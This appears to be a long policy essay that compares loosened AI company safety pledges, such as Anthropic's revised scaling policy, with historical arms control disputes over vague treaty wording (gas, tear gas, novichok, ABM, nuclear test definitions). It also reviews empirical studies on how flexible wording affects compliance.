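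The defence is right about the text, since the old policy allowed revision and Anthropic revised it openly. But the warning weakens the main argument for the change. Since October 2024 the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The company would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. So the old version already gave Anthropic a way out of the problem it describes, and Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

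Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could point to a reckless rival. Under its current policy it may continue by default, and has to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Even then, the duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Uncertainty about rivals is now a reason to continue, when it used to be a reason to pause. With the leading companies only months apart, the condition about competitors may never be met.

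In exchange, Anthropic has taken on duties to explain itself. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and state why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic also says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and it voluntarily delayed training in November. These duties are easier to check than the old promise because anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but a company can fulfil them all without ever pausing development.

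The law may not enforce the conditions in these policies. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice in May, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and noted that its main framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Companies have ordinary reasons to write separate documents, since a statute has its own definitions and deadlines, but doing so also allows a company to put its most demanding promises in a text that no regulator enforces.

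## Arms control disputes over what a treaty forbade

Governments argued over qualifiers and undefined terms in weapons treaties long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. Some of these disputes lasted decades, long enough to show how states used the vague wording and what, if anything, ended the disagreement.

### Gas shells and gas cylinders

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The agreement, published in full in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, applied only to wars between states that had joined it, and it stopped applying as soon as a state that had not joined entered the war.

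The words "sole object" kept the ban from covering ordinary high-explosive shells, which also give off poisonous fumes and which nobody at the conference meant to prohibit. But they also permitted any shell that spread gas and did something else as well. In October 1914, German guns near Neuve-Chapelle fired shells that held an irritant powder packed around shrapnel balls. The powder was so weak that the French apparently didn't notice it, but the balls gave the shells a second object. Google's phrase "principal purpose" would at least have required somebody to judge which object mattered more.

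On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. The 1899 Hague Declaration on asphyxiating gases banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread such gases. The cylinders had no other object, but they weren't projectiles, so on a literal reading the declaration didn't cover them. The Allies relied on the purpose of the rule. In their view, governments had renounced gas as a weapon and had mentioned projectiles only because they expected armies to deliver it that way.

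The literal reading exempted Germany from only one text. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the declaration as applying an older customary ban on poison to one particular weapon. The Hague Regulations, which the same conference adopted, also banned poison and poisoned weapons, regardless of how an army delivered them. Lawyers could still argue about whether "poison" included a cloud of gas or only things like poisoned wells.

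No court or commission had the authority to settle the question during the war. The Allies called the attack a breach but then copied it, and Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September. Both sides later fired shells that carried little but gas, which the declaration forbade on any reading while it applied. It lapsed in April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never joined, entered the war. According to *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*, the Hague conferences had little effect on warfare in the first quarter of the century. Better wording would probably not have changed that, since armies also used weapons that the declaration plainly covered.

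The 1899 Hague Declaration covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped both limits and banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices".

### Tear gas in Vietnam

The new wording was much more general, and it led to an argument about tear gas, which police forces used on their own citizens. The English text has "or other gases", but the equally authentic French text has "ou similaires", meaning "or similar". Tear gas is certainly another gas, but whether it is similar to chlorine is open to dispute. Britain told a disarmament commission in 1930 that it read the Protocol as covering tear gas, and France agreed.

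In March 1965 newspapers reported that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas in combat. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, and its officials argued that the Protocol didn't cover tear gas anyway, because the gas rarely killed anyone, police used it at home, and it was more humane than a grenade. Critics replied that the text doesn't distinguish between lethal and harmless gases. They also objected that troops were using the gas to drive people from tunnels and bunkers into the open, where other weapons could kill them. A flat rule also has a practical justification, because soldiers who see a cloud coming can't tell what is in it and may respond with something worse.

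In December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 for the strict reading, with 36 abstentions. Only Australia and Portugal sided with the United States. The vote was not binding, and a few weeks later Britain announced that CS, the main gas in question, fell outside the Protocol because it was less harmful than the tear gases of 1930. The Protocol's general wording thus supported the strict reading, but states could still reject it.

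Pressure from the US Senate did more to end the practice than the wording of the Protocol. President Nixon wanted to ratify the Protocol, partly to strengthen his position in talks on a wider chemical weapons treaty, but the Senate's foreign relations committee would not accept his exception for tear gas. President Ford broke the deadlock by renouncing the first use of tear gas in war "as a matter of national policy", and the United States ratified in 1975. His executive order kept some exceptions, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war and rescuing downed pilots. The administration changed its conduct without ever conceding that the Protocol covered tear gas.

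The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 explicitly allows its members to use riot control agents for policing but not "as a method of warfare". It doesn't define that phrase, and the United States still maintains President Ford's exceptions for some wartime uses.

### Novichok and the list of chemicals

In March 2018 somebody smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. The agent was a novichok, one of a group that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal and his daughter Yulia survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain accused Russian military intelligence of the attack, and Russia denied involvement.

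The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and in 2018 novichok agents weren't on any of them. Some scholars see this as a problem caused by too much precision. They say Russia had found a poison that the drafters failed to list, so other governments had to amend the treaty before they could accuse Russia of a breach.

That account misreads the Convention. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and Article II defines the weapons by their intended use. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Under Article II,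 the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", such as declarations and routine inspections, and do not define what counts as a weapon.

| Chemical and use | On a schedule? | Chemical weapon under Article II? |
|---|---|---|
| A few grams of sarin, for testing an antidote | Yes | No |
| Novichok on a door handle, in March 2018 | No | Yes |
| Chlorine at a waterworks | No | No |
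| Chlorine in cylinders, for release over a trench | No | Yes |

Governments also applied the Convention this way. Britain accused Russia of breaching it within days of the attack, without waiting for an amendment. Chlorine has never been on a schedule, but in 2021 the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. In the Skripal case, the obstacle was proving who did it. Russia denied responsibility, and the inspectors who confirmed Britain's identification of the poison had no mandate to name a culprit. In June 2018 members voted to let the organisation that runs the Convention identify perpetrators in some cases.

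The gap in the schedules did matter in a smaller way, because a government that makes a listed nerve agent must declare the facility, admit inspectors and keep within tight limits on quantity and trade. If the agent is unlisted, outsiders have to discover the work before they can object to it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding very broad families of compounds, while Russia wanted to narrow some of these and add others. Members agreed on new entries in November 2019, which took effect in June 2020. That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related compound that still wasn't listed. The head of the organisation said that poisoning a person with a nerve agent counts as using a chemical weapon, whether or not the agent is listed.

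A chemical weapons treaty can include both a list of specific chemicals and a general ban on any chemical intended as a weapon. Inspectors need the list to know which factories to visit, but it will always be out of date. The general ban also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

### Missile defence and "other physical principles"

Another dispute was over whether a treaty contained a list or a general ban. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. Each gave up nationwide defences against the other's long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. Each could keep two small defence sites on land, later reduced to one. Article V forbade them to "develop, test, or deploy" any ABM system or component based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles.

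The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty doesn't define "develop", and weapons engineers use the word for everything from a sketch to a finished missile. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype or a breadboard model (a working assembly of the parts that isn't yet in its final form) left the laboratory for field testing. He said an important reason for starting the ban there was that neither country could use satellites or its other means of observation to check what happened in the other's laboratories. He also said the Soviet side understood the word in the same way.

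This put the line later than a cautious drafter might have liked, since a laboratory can do a great deal of work on a forbidden weapon before crossing it. But each side could see when the other had crossed it. The delegations also recorded how they understood other terms. In the negotiating record reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet delegation confirms a common understanding of what a test range was.

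In the 1980s Soviet negotiators tried to extend the ban to some research but had trouble saying where it should begin. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* reports that they described the banned work inconsistently. At one point they used a Russian term for "experimental model" that usually meant a device built in a scientific institute to show that an idea could work. Later they described a stage at which designers had already settled a weapon's principles and technical features. The CIA thought they were partly trying to describe American weapons development in terms taken from Soviet development, which followed a different sequence.

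The bigger fight was over what counted as an ABM system. Article II defines one as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, a supplement, covers systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers (quoted in full in De Tar, 1988, *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*). If such systems appeared with components "capable of substituting for" the existing ones, limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement.

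In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to defend the country against missiles, partly with weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of such systems if they used new physical principles. On this broad reading, Article II was a list of the three components that existed in 1972, and only Agreed Statement D applied to anything newer. The two readings agreed about most systems:

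| System | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor rocket in orbit | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
| Laser in orbit | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed; deployment only by agreement |
| Laser at a fixed test range on land | Development and testing allowed; deployment only by agreement | The same |

The best argument for the broad reading, as *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) puts it, was that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future systems. But the statement still served two purposes on the traditional reading. It opens by referring to Article III, which covers the permitted sites on land, and it made explicit that neither side could install lasers there without agreement. It also made substitution the test for whether a new device counted as a component.

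The broad reading also implied, oddly, that the superpowers had banned an orbiting rocket, whose limits they knew, while allowing tests of an orbiting laser that might work much better. De Tar notes that supporters of the broad reading never explained why the drafters would take such care over existing systems and neglect future ones. The word "currently" also counts against the broad reading, because a Soviet negotiator said in 1976 that the drafters had inserted it precisely so that the treaty would cover later systems.

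Evidence outside the treaty's text strongly favoured the traditional reading. When the Department of State (1972) sent the treaty to the president, it described Article II as defining ABM systems by their function. American arms control officials repeated the traditional reading to Congress every year from 1978 to 1985. De Tar also reports that only two senators voted against the treaty in 1972. One of them objected that it would stop work on space-based defences, which makes sense only if he and his colleagues read the treaty that way.

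Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, relied heavily on the classified negotiating record, where he found that Soviet delegates had resisted American proposals on future systems. They had resisted for a time, but mostly over systems at fixed sites. Few outsiders could check that record, but the Senate's hearings were largely public, and readers soon found that Sofaer's study had omitted or misrepresented important statements in them. He withdrew the claim that the hearings supported him.

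Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the armed services committee, published three studies that rejected the broad reading. In late 1987 Congress barred spending on tests that went beyond the traditional reading. The administration had already said it would keep to the traditional reading for the time being, while insisting that the broad one was "fully justified". President Clinton's administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993. The better legal argument prevailed after eight years, but through a spending restriction and a change of government, since neither superpower had agreed to let a court decide.

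### Speed limits for interceptors

Another ambiguity in the ABM Treaty took as long to resolve. The treaty didn't limit defences against short-range missiles, but it forbade either side to give them the ability to stop long-range ones or to test them "in an ABM mode". In 1972 the negotiators gave neither phrase an exact technical meaning, partly because the Soviet Union didn't want limits on its air defences. By the 1990s the United States was developing interceptors for shorter-range missiles that might conceivably stop some long-range ones.

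In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on numbers for the targets that either side could use in tests. According to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), these targets could fly no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. Warheads on intercontinental missiles arrive at about 7 kilometres per second, so the limit left a clear gap. Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the final agreements also divided interceptors at 3 kilometres per second:

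| Interceptor speed | Target speed in tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km/s | 4.5 km/s | The treaty doesn't limit it |
| 2.5 km/s | 6 km/s | It loses the exemption |
| 4 km/s | 4.5 km/s | Each country decides for itself whether it complies |
| 4 km/s | 6 km/s | Forbidden |

Radars and satellites can measure these speeds during a test flight, so each side could check the other. But the third row, which covered the systems that worried Russia most, is a self-judging clause. The presidents set exact terms where they agreed and let each country decide the disputed case for itself. They also reused language from 1972 to ban space-based components "based on other physical principles" that could substitute for interceptor missiles of this kind.

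The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the documents that September, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, but Clinton never sent them to the Senate and they didn't take effect. President George W. Bush gave formal notice of US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, a summary of the treaty's history. He wanted a national missile defence, and with the traditional reading back in place he couldn't plausibly claim that the treaty allowed one, so he had to withdraw openly and give six months' notice.

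### India's peaceful explosion

India tested a nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement. India had promised to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only" and made a similar promise about heavy water from the United States.

India argued that it was studying explosions for mining and earth-moving. This was more plausible then than it seems now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had set off dozens of nuclear explosions for such purposes. Canada answered that a nuclear device for moving earth is also a bomb. It had told India so in 1971 and warned that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, but India had not accepted that interpretation. Each government therefore knew what the other meant by "peaceful", and neither changed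 the text.

Canada suspended its nuclear aid to India within days of the 1974 test. Suppliers of nuclear technology then began to coordinate their export rules, and from 1978 they required buyers to promise not to use the exports for any nuclear explosive device, whatever its intended purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to join, already covered "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, said that the 1974 device had been a bomb.

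### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 avoids the argument about peaceful purposes by banning "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". China demanded an exception for peaceful explosions until the last months of the talks. But the treaty doesn't define "explosion", and laboratories had reasons to care whether very small ones counted. According to Small Wars Journal, low-yield explosions were called experiments until the United States adopted a zero-yield policy in 1995.

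The "zero-yield" rule allows experiments that release some nuclear energy, as long as the chain reaction is subcritical, meaning that it dies away. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If every 1,000 splits cause 900 more, which cause 810, and so on, the reaction dies away after about 10,000 splits in all. If every 1,000 splits cause 1,100 more, the reaction grows and is called supercritical. After 100 rounds, which take roughly a millionth of a second, a round is almost 14,000 times as large as the first. The rule forbids supercritical experiments, however little energy they release before the device blows itself apart.

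Researchers disagree about how firm that rule is. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating parties understood a nuclear explosion to mean a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that the treaty lacks an agreed definition and that zero yield is more a political distinction than a technical one. Both accounts can be true if the negotiators shared an understanding but didn't write it into the treaty. An unwritten understanding is weaker than a written definition, though, because a government can later deny having shared it.

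On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a "yield-producing" nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT (Michigan Public, 2026). *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, calls these the most far-reaching American accusations against China since both countries signed the treaty. China called the charge completely groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

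This is mainly a dispute about facts. DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the test by *decoupling*, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Liang reports that the treaty organisation's sensors can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. That day they picked up two events far below that level, twelve seconds apart. Decoupling in hard rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 300-ton test could look like one of 8 to 15 tons. In salt the factor can reach 70. Analysts disagree about the site's geology. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake, while Liang writes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. A Norwegian seismic institute could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, and satellite pictures of one part of the site showed no significant change.

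Inspectors might find out what happened in the tunnel, which a definition of "explosion" can't settle. But the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out that nobody can order a short-notice inspection until the treaty enters into force. The United States and China haven't ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The definition would matter more if China admitted to an experiment that had only just become supercritical and argued that this wasn't an explosion, but so far it hasn't.

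President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, which leaves American intelligence agencies to judge what those countries are doing. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that any resumption of testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The American government has also tried to improve detection by blowing up conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, according to Trevithick (2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

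Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the five main nuclear powers negotiate a definition. If the United States insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that allows very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under transparent monitoring. Such an agreement would move the limit to roughly what sensors can detect, much as the ABM negotiators did with "develop". The drawback would be greater here, because tests of 100 to 1,000 tons can help a country improve its weapon designs, according to an American scientific report that Liang cites.

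### What helped

Negotiating records helped most when opponents could read them. Opponents quickly refuted Sofaer's claims about the public hearings, but took much longer to answer his claims about the secret record. A record also has to show that both sides shared an understanding. In its letters to India, Canada clearly stated what it took "peaceful" to mean, but the letters also recorded India's refusal to accept that interpretation.

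The ABM Treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries could raise doubts in private and engineers could discuss particular radars and missiles instead of each other's honesty. In 1978 and 1985 it produced agreements that clarified "tested in an ABM mode". But the commission could not impose an answer, and it couldn't resolve the argument over lasers because one government had a large programme that depended on the outcome.

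Observable criteria worked even between enemies. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from any coast or border it could have been watching. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. But its position and direction were visible by satellite, and they suited early warning much better. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

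In the cases of Krasnoyarsk and India's explosion, both governments also used a permitted purpose as an excuse. A ban defined by purpose is much weaker when whoever made the promise only has to announce a peaceful purpose. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger because it permits toxic chemicals only for allowed purposes, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. A government that claims to need nerve agent for antidote research can justify a few grams but not ten tonnes.

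### Where software is different

AI developers can borrow some of these methods, but several depended on physical facts that don't hold for software. The ABM negotiators could start their ban at field testing because a missile defence that never leaves the laboratory can't stop a missile. An AI company can train, test and use a model without moving it out of the building, so a ban that applied only once a model left would miss one already doing harm inside. The ban has to start earlier, at a stage where outsiders can see less. Satellite photographs can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving an ordinary one.

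Quantities don't help much to show what an AI model is for, either. Ten tonnes of nerve agent is evidence of a weapons programme because research doesn't need that much. One copy of a model is enough for both research and misuse, and anyone who has the file can make more. Changing the model's purpose may take only new instructions, whereas an army that wants to use a waterworks' chlorine as a weapon has to move it and find a way to release it near the enemy.

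Treaty bodies are also slow. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to agree on adding novichok to its schedules, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. In most of these disputes, another government had signed the same text and could retaliate, cut off supplies or refuse the next agreement. A company that publishes a pledge on its own website has no co-signatory that could respond in these ways.

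Software should in one respect be easier to inspect than nuclear tests, because a training run can leave detailed logs of what the developer ran, on how many chips and for how long. An underground explosion destroys most of the evidence, so seismologists have to argue over faint signals recorded hundreds of kilometres away. An inspector who had a developer's logs, and some way to confirm that they were complete, could learn more about a model's history than anyone outside China knows about what happened on 22 June 2020. The inspector would need the developer's consent or a government order to see the logs.

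## What studies find about vague wording and behaviour

Arms control disputes show how governments used the words they had signed, but not what they would have done under a different text. Comparing firm promises with loose ones doesn't settle that either, because negotiators tend to use firm wording for things everyone was going to do anyway and looser wording when keeping the promise would be hard. If states then keep the firm promises and neglect the loose ones, the cause may be the difficulty and not the wording. To separate the two, a researcher needs promises whose wording had little to do with how hard they were to keep.

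### Three days in Paris

In 1991 fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris to discuss national human rights institutions, public bodies such as ombudsmen and commissions that investigate abuses or advise on laws. Only a few governments sent anyone, and the organisers hadn't planned to write standards. Four participants, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted some privately. Their text appeared on the third and last day, and the meeting adopted it without debate. In 1993 the UN General Assembly endorsed these Paris Principles, unchanged and without a vote, as a non-binding guide for all countries.

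Governments therefore had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, used this accident to study wording. They recorded which of 22 safeguards each of 107 countries had given its institution. The Principles firmly recommend eight of these, such as the power to start an investigation without waiting for a complaint, and weakly recommend nine, such as the power to hear individuals' complaints. They don't mention the other five, such as a rule against dismissing officials without cause.

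Ignorance seems to explain much of the sorting. Latin American ombudsmen were barely represented, and features typical of them were mostly put in the weak group or left out of the text. An assistant to the Australian delegate recalled that nobody had Google and that they hadn't known Spain's human rights ombudsman existed.

The firm and weak groups of safeguards were also similar at the start. Institutions founded before the meeting had, on average, 63 percent of the safeguards that the Principles later recommended firmly and 64 percent of those they recommended weakly. Experts rated the two groups about equally hard to introduce. They rated the firm group as slightly more important, but that was two decades later, when the Principles may have influenced their opinions.

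Among institutions founded after the meeting, the probability of having a given safeguard was 55 percent if the Principles didn't mention it and 74 percent if they recommended it firmly. Institutions were no more likely to have a weakly recommended safeguard than one the Principles didn't mention. The gap between no mention and a firm recommendation was wider in authoritarian states (42 versus 81 percent) than in democracies (60 versus 73 percent).

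Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting:

| Countries | Firmly recommended safeguards | Weakly recommended safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% before, 78% after | 65% before, 58% after |
| Democracies | 65% before, 76% after | 65% before, 64% after |
| Authoritarian states | 65% before, 81% after | 64% before, 44% after |

This comparison is less reliable because the countries in the earlier and later groups differ. The fall from 64 to 44 percent is statistically significant but is based on only 30 countries. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted approval without a powerful watchdog, so they provided what was set out in firm language and did less about the rest.

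But safeguards that the Principles left out also became rarer in authoritarian states, and the two declines are too similar to tell apart statistically. So a weak recommendation seems to do no good, but the figures don't show that it does more harm than no recommendation.

A weak recommendation can be useful to a government that wants to do less, as it was in Chile. When the government designed the human rights institution it set up in 2009, it left out the power to hear individual complaints. The UN human rights representative in the region objected that every other Latin American institution had this power. The minister in charge replied that under the Paris Principles it was "not indispensable". He was right about the text, so he could present an institution weaker than those in neighbouring countries as meeting the international standard.

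### "Shall" and "may"

Linos and Pegram call wording flexible if it is imprecise, optional or conditional. But they sorted the safeguards mainly by whether the Principles use "shall" or "may", so the study is mostly about whether a text requires something or only permits it, and much less about undefined terms.

Their examples in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, show the difference. One firm recommendation is that institutions "shall" have as broad a mandate as possible, which is quite vague because people can argue about what is possible. One weak recommendation is that institutions "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints". Anyone can check whether an institution has that power, but a country that withholds it hasn't gone against the text.

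The finding applies most directly to the verbs in AI pledges. Anthropic's statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in some cases resembles a "may", and on this evidence we should expect little more from it than if Anthropic had said nothing. A company that says it "will not" build AGI uses a firm verb but leaves "AGI" undefined, and we can't predict from the Paris Principles what such a company will do.

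Grading also reinforced the firm wording. A network of human rights institutions gave an "A" to members with all the firmly recommended safeguards. Linos and Pegram suspect that these grades helped the safeguards to spread, although a good grade brought little beyond status and the right to speak in some UN bodies. The word "shall" gave the graders a definite requirement to check. It may achieve less when those who make a promise also judge whether they have kept it, as with most AI safety frameworks.

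The study also measures powers on paper, and an institution can have every safeguard without using them. But in a survey of 36 experts, institutions with more of the 22 safeguards were rated more effective, including in authoritarian states. Linos and Pegram also found tentative evidence that Pakistan, Iran and China would have set up institutions sooner if the Principles had demanded less.

### A treaty about satellites

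To study how well definitions apply to new technology, Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, recruited 450 law students and lawyers through five American law schools. He asked each to write a legal opinion about an imaginary treaty, whose wording he assigned at random. The best opinions, judged partly on persuasiveness, won shares of about $25,000 in prizes. Half the participants spent more than two hours on the task.

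The scenario is set in 2039. An Orbital Convention allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and unlimited "permitted" ones. One country has invented a new satellite but already has its 1,000 restricted satellites, so it can launch the new one only if it counts as permitted. Canfil varied three things, each with two versions, for eight combinations.

| What varied | First version | Second version |
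|---|---|---|
| The satellite | Ordinary: it returns to its starting point, though not on every pass | Novel: its path never quite repeats, and it orbits a point set by the Earth, Moon and Sun together |
| The treaty's definition | Specific: it refers, for example, to orbits around a "planetary barycenter", a centre of mass | Imprecise: it refers to orbits around a "gravitational centerpoint" |
| The client | A neutral registration office | The government that invented the satellite and calls it a top national priority |

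Participants judged the satellite restricted or permitted, or said they didn't know, and rated their confidence. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point scale, six points from end to end, with negative numbers for permitted and positive numbers for restricted.

For the ordinary satellite, the specific treaty moved answers 1.659 points further towards "restricted" than the imprecise treaty did. This effect reversed for the novel satellite. The regression's *interaction* term, which measures how much the effect of specific wording changes when the satellite is novel instead of ordinary, was −4.837. The effect for the novel satellite was therefore 1.659 − 4.837, or about 3.2 points away from "restricted".

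Suppose, purely for illustration, that the imprecise treaty produced an average answer of +1 for both satellites:

| Treaty | Ordinary satellite | Novel satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Specific | +2.7 | −2.2 |
| Effect of specific wording | +1.7 | −3.2 |

Advisers given the specific treaty were fairly sure that it restricted one satellite and fairly sure that it permitted the other. On average, those given the imprecise treaty leaned towards "restricted" for both, including the one its imaginary drafters had not foreseen.

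The client made little difference. Advisers who worked for the inventing government gave answers that were 0.272 points more permissive, less than a twentieth of the length of the scale. The gap is not statistically significant. Chance could easily have produced it even if the client had no effect, though the result doesn't prove that the effect is zero.

The client did influence the reasons advisers gave. Canfil used software to find recurring themes in the opinions, then looked at the opinions that recommended restriction. In these, advisers to the neutral office relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while advisers to the government wrote more about credibility and legitimacy, warning in effect that other countries would treat a launch as a breach.

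Canfil explains the results by the difference between general and vague wording. In his account, readers tend to agree that a general word covers a new invention, while a vague word lets readers with different interests choose different interpretations.

The experiment supports the first half of that explanation much better than the second. In the imprecise treaty, two of the four provisions that Canfil varied became general and the other two became vague, so no group of advisers saw a treaty that was only vague. Canfil argues that this made the test harder, because the vague provisions should have moved advisers towards permission and the general ones evidently outweighed them. But that assumes vagueness has the effect he expects, when the vague provisions may have had no effect or may have made cautious advisers more cautious. To find out, he would have needed one treaty with only general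 provisions and another with only vague ones.

The specific treaty also fails partly because of how the study was designed. Its definition mentions a planet, and the novel satellite differs in exactly that respect. Real inventions may differ in ways that a specific rule doesn't mention, and the rule would then still apply. Canfil's historical cases, tear gas and novichok, are weaker evidence than he suggests, because the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a general ban as well as its list of chemicals.

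Advisers competing for prizes in a writing contest also have different incentives from a government that wants to launch a satellite. A government can ask several lawyers and keep the opinion it likes best. If one adviser in five would call the satellite permitted, and a government consults ten independently, the chance that at least one gives the answer it wants is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The government could therefore get the opinion it wants even if the average opinion is strict. Canfil might answer that an opinion is only useful if it persuades other countries, and that relying on an odd one would hurt the government. That is a fair point about treaties between states that watch each other closely, but a company that publishes a pledge alone may only need an opinion that satisfies its own board.

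### Environmental agreements

*Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) models environmental treaties. Each government has a level of effort it would choose by itself and a higher level that would be best for all the members together, and it dislikes moving away from either. How much it minds missing the shared level equals the treaty's precision, *a*, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplied by the weight the government gives to its international reputation, *r*.

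Each of these losses grows with the square of the distance. If we ignore differences in how well governments can carry out their policies, the best choice is a weighted average:

effort = (own level + *ar* × shared level) / (1 + *ar*)

In an invented example, ten countries join a treaty, each would make 1 unit of effort alone, and the shared level is 10.

| Precision of the treaty | Effort if *r* = 1 | Effort if *r* = 4 |
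|---|---|---|
| 0 (completely vague) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 (completely precise) | 5.5 | 8.2 |

Under a completely vague treaty, every government does what it would have done anyway, however much it cares about its reputation, because nobody can say that it fell short. But even a perfectly precise treaty brings a government close to the shared level only if it cares a great deal about what others think. A government with an *r* of zero ignores the treaty however it is worded.

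This follows from how Kassab and Zaki built the model, in which vagueness always weakens the effect of reputation. They leave out the possibility that a vague limit makes a cautious government stay well short of it. The model also covers decisions about how much of something to do, while a promise not to build often concerns a single yes-or-no decision.

Their data cover five agreements: the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol, the UN climate convention, and the Kyoto and Paris agreements. They score each from 0 to 2 on six features. Montreal and Kyoto get 10 points out of 12, Paris gets 5, and the two framework conventions get 4 each. Countries with a higher score for vagueness emitted more carbon dioxide. One more unit of vagueness goes with emissions about 3 percent higher (the coefficient is 0.0309, with emissions measured as a logarithm).

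That figure is weak evidence. Three of the six features are monitoring, sanctions and help for developing countries, so an agreement can count as precise because it has inspectors or funding. Two of the agreements cover gases that damage the ozone layer, not carbon dioxide. When Kassab and Zaki used a larger sample without a control for institutional quality, the coefficient fell to 0.021 and was no longer statistically significant.

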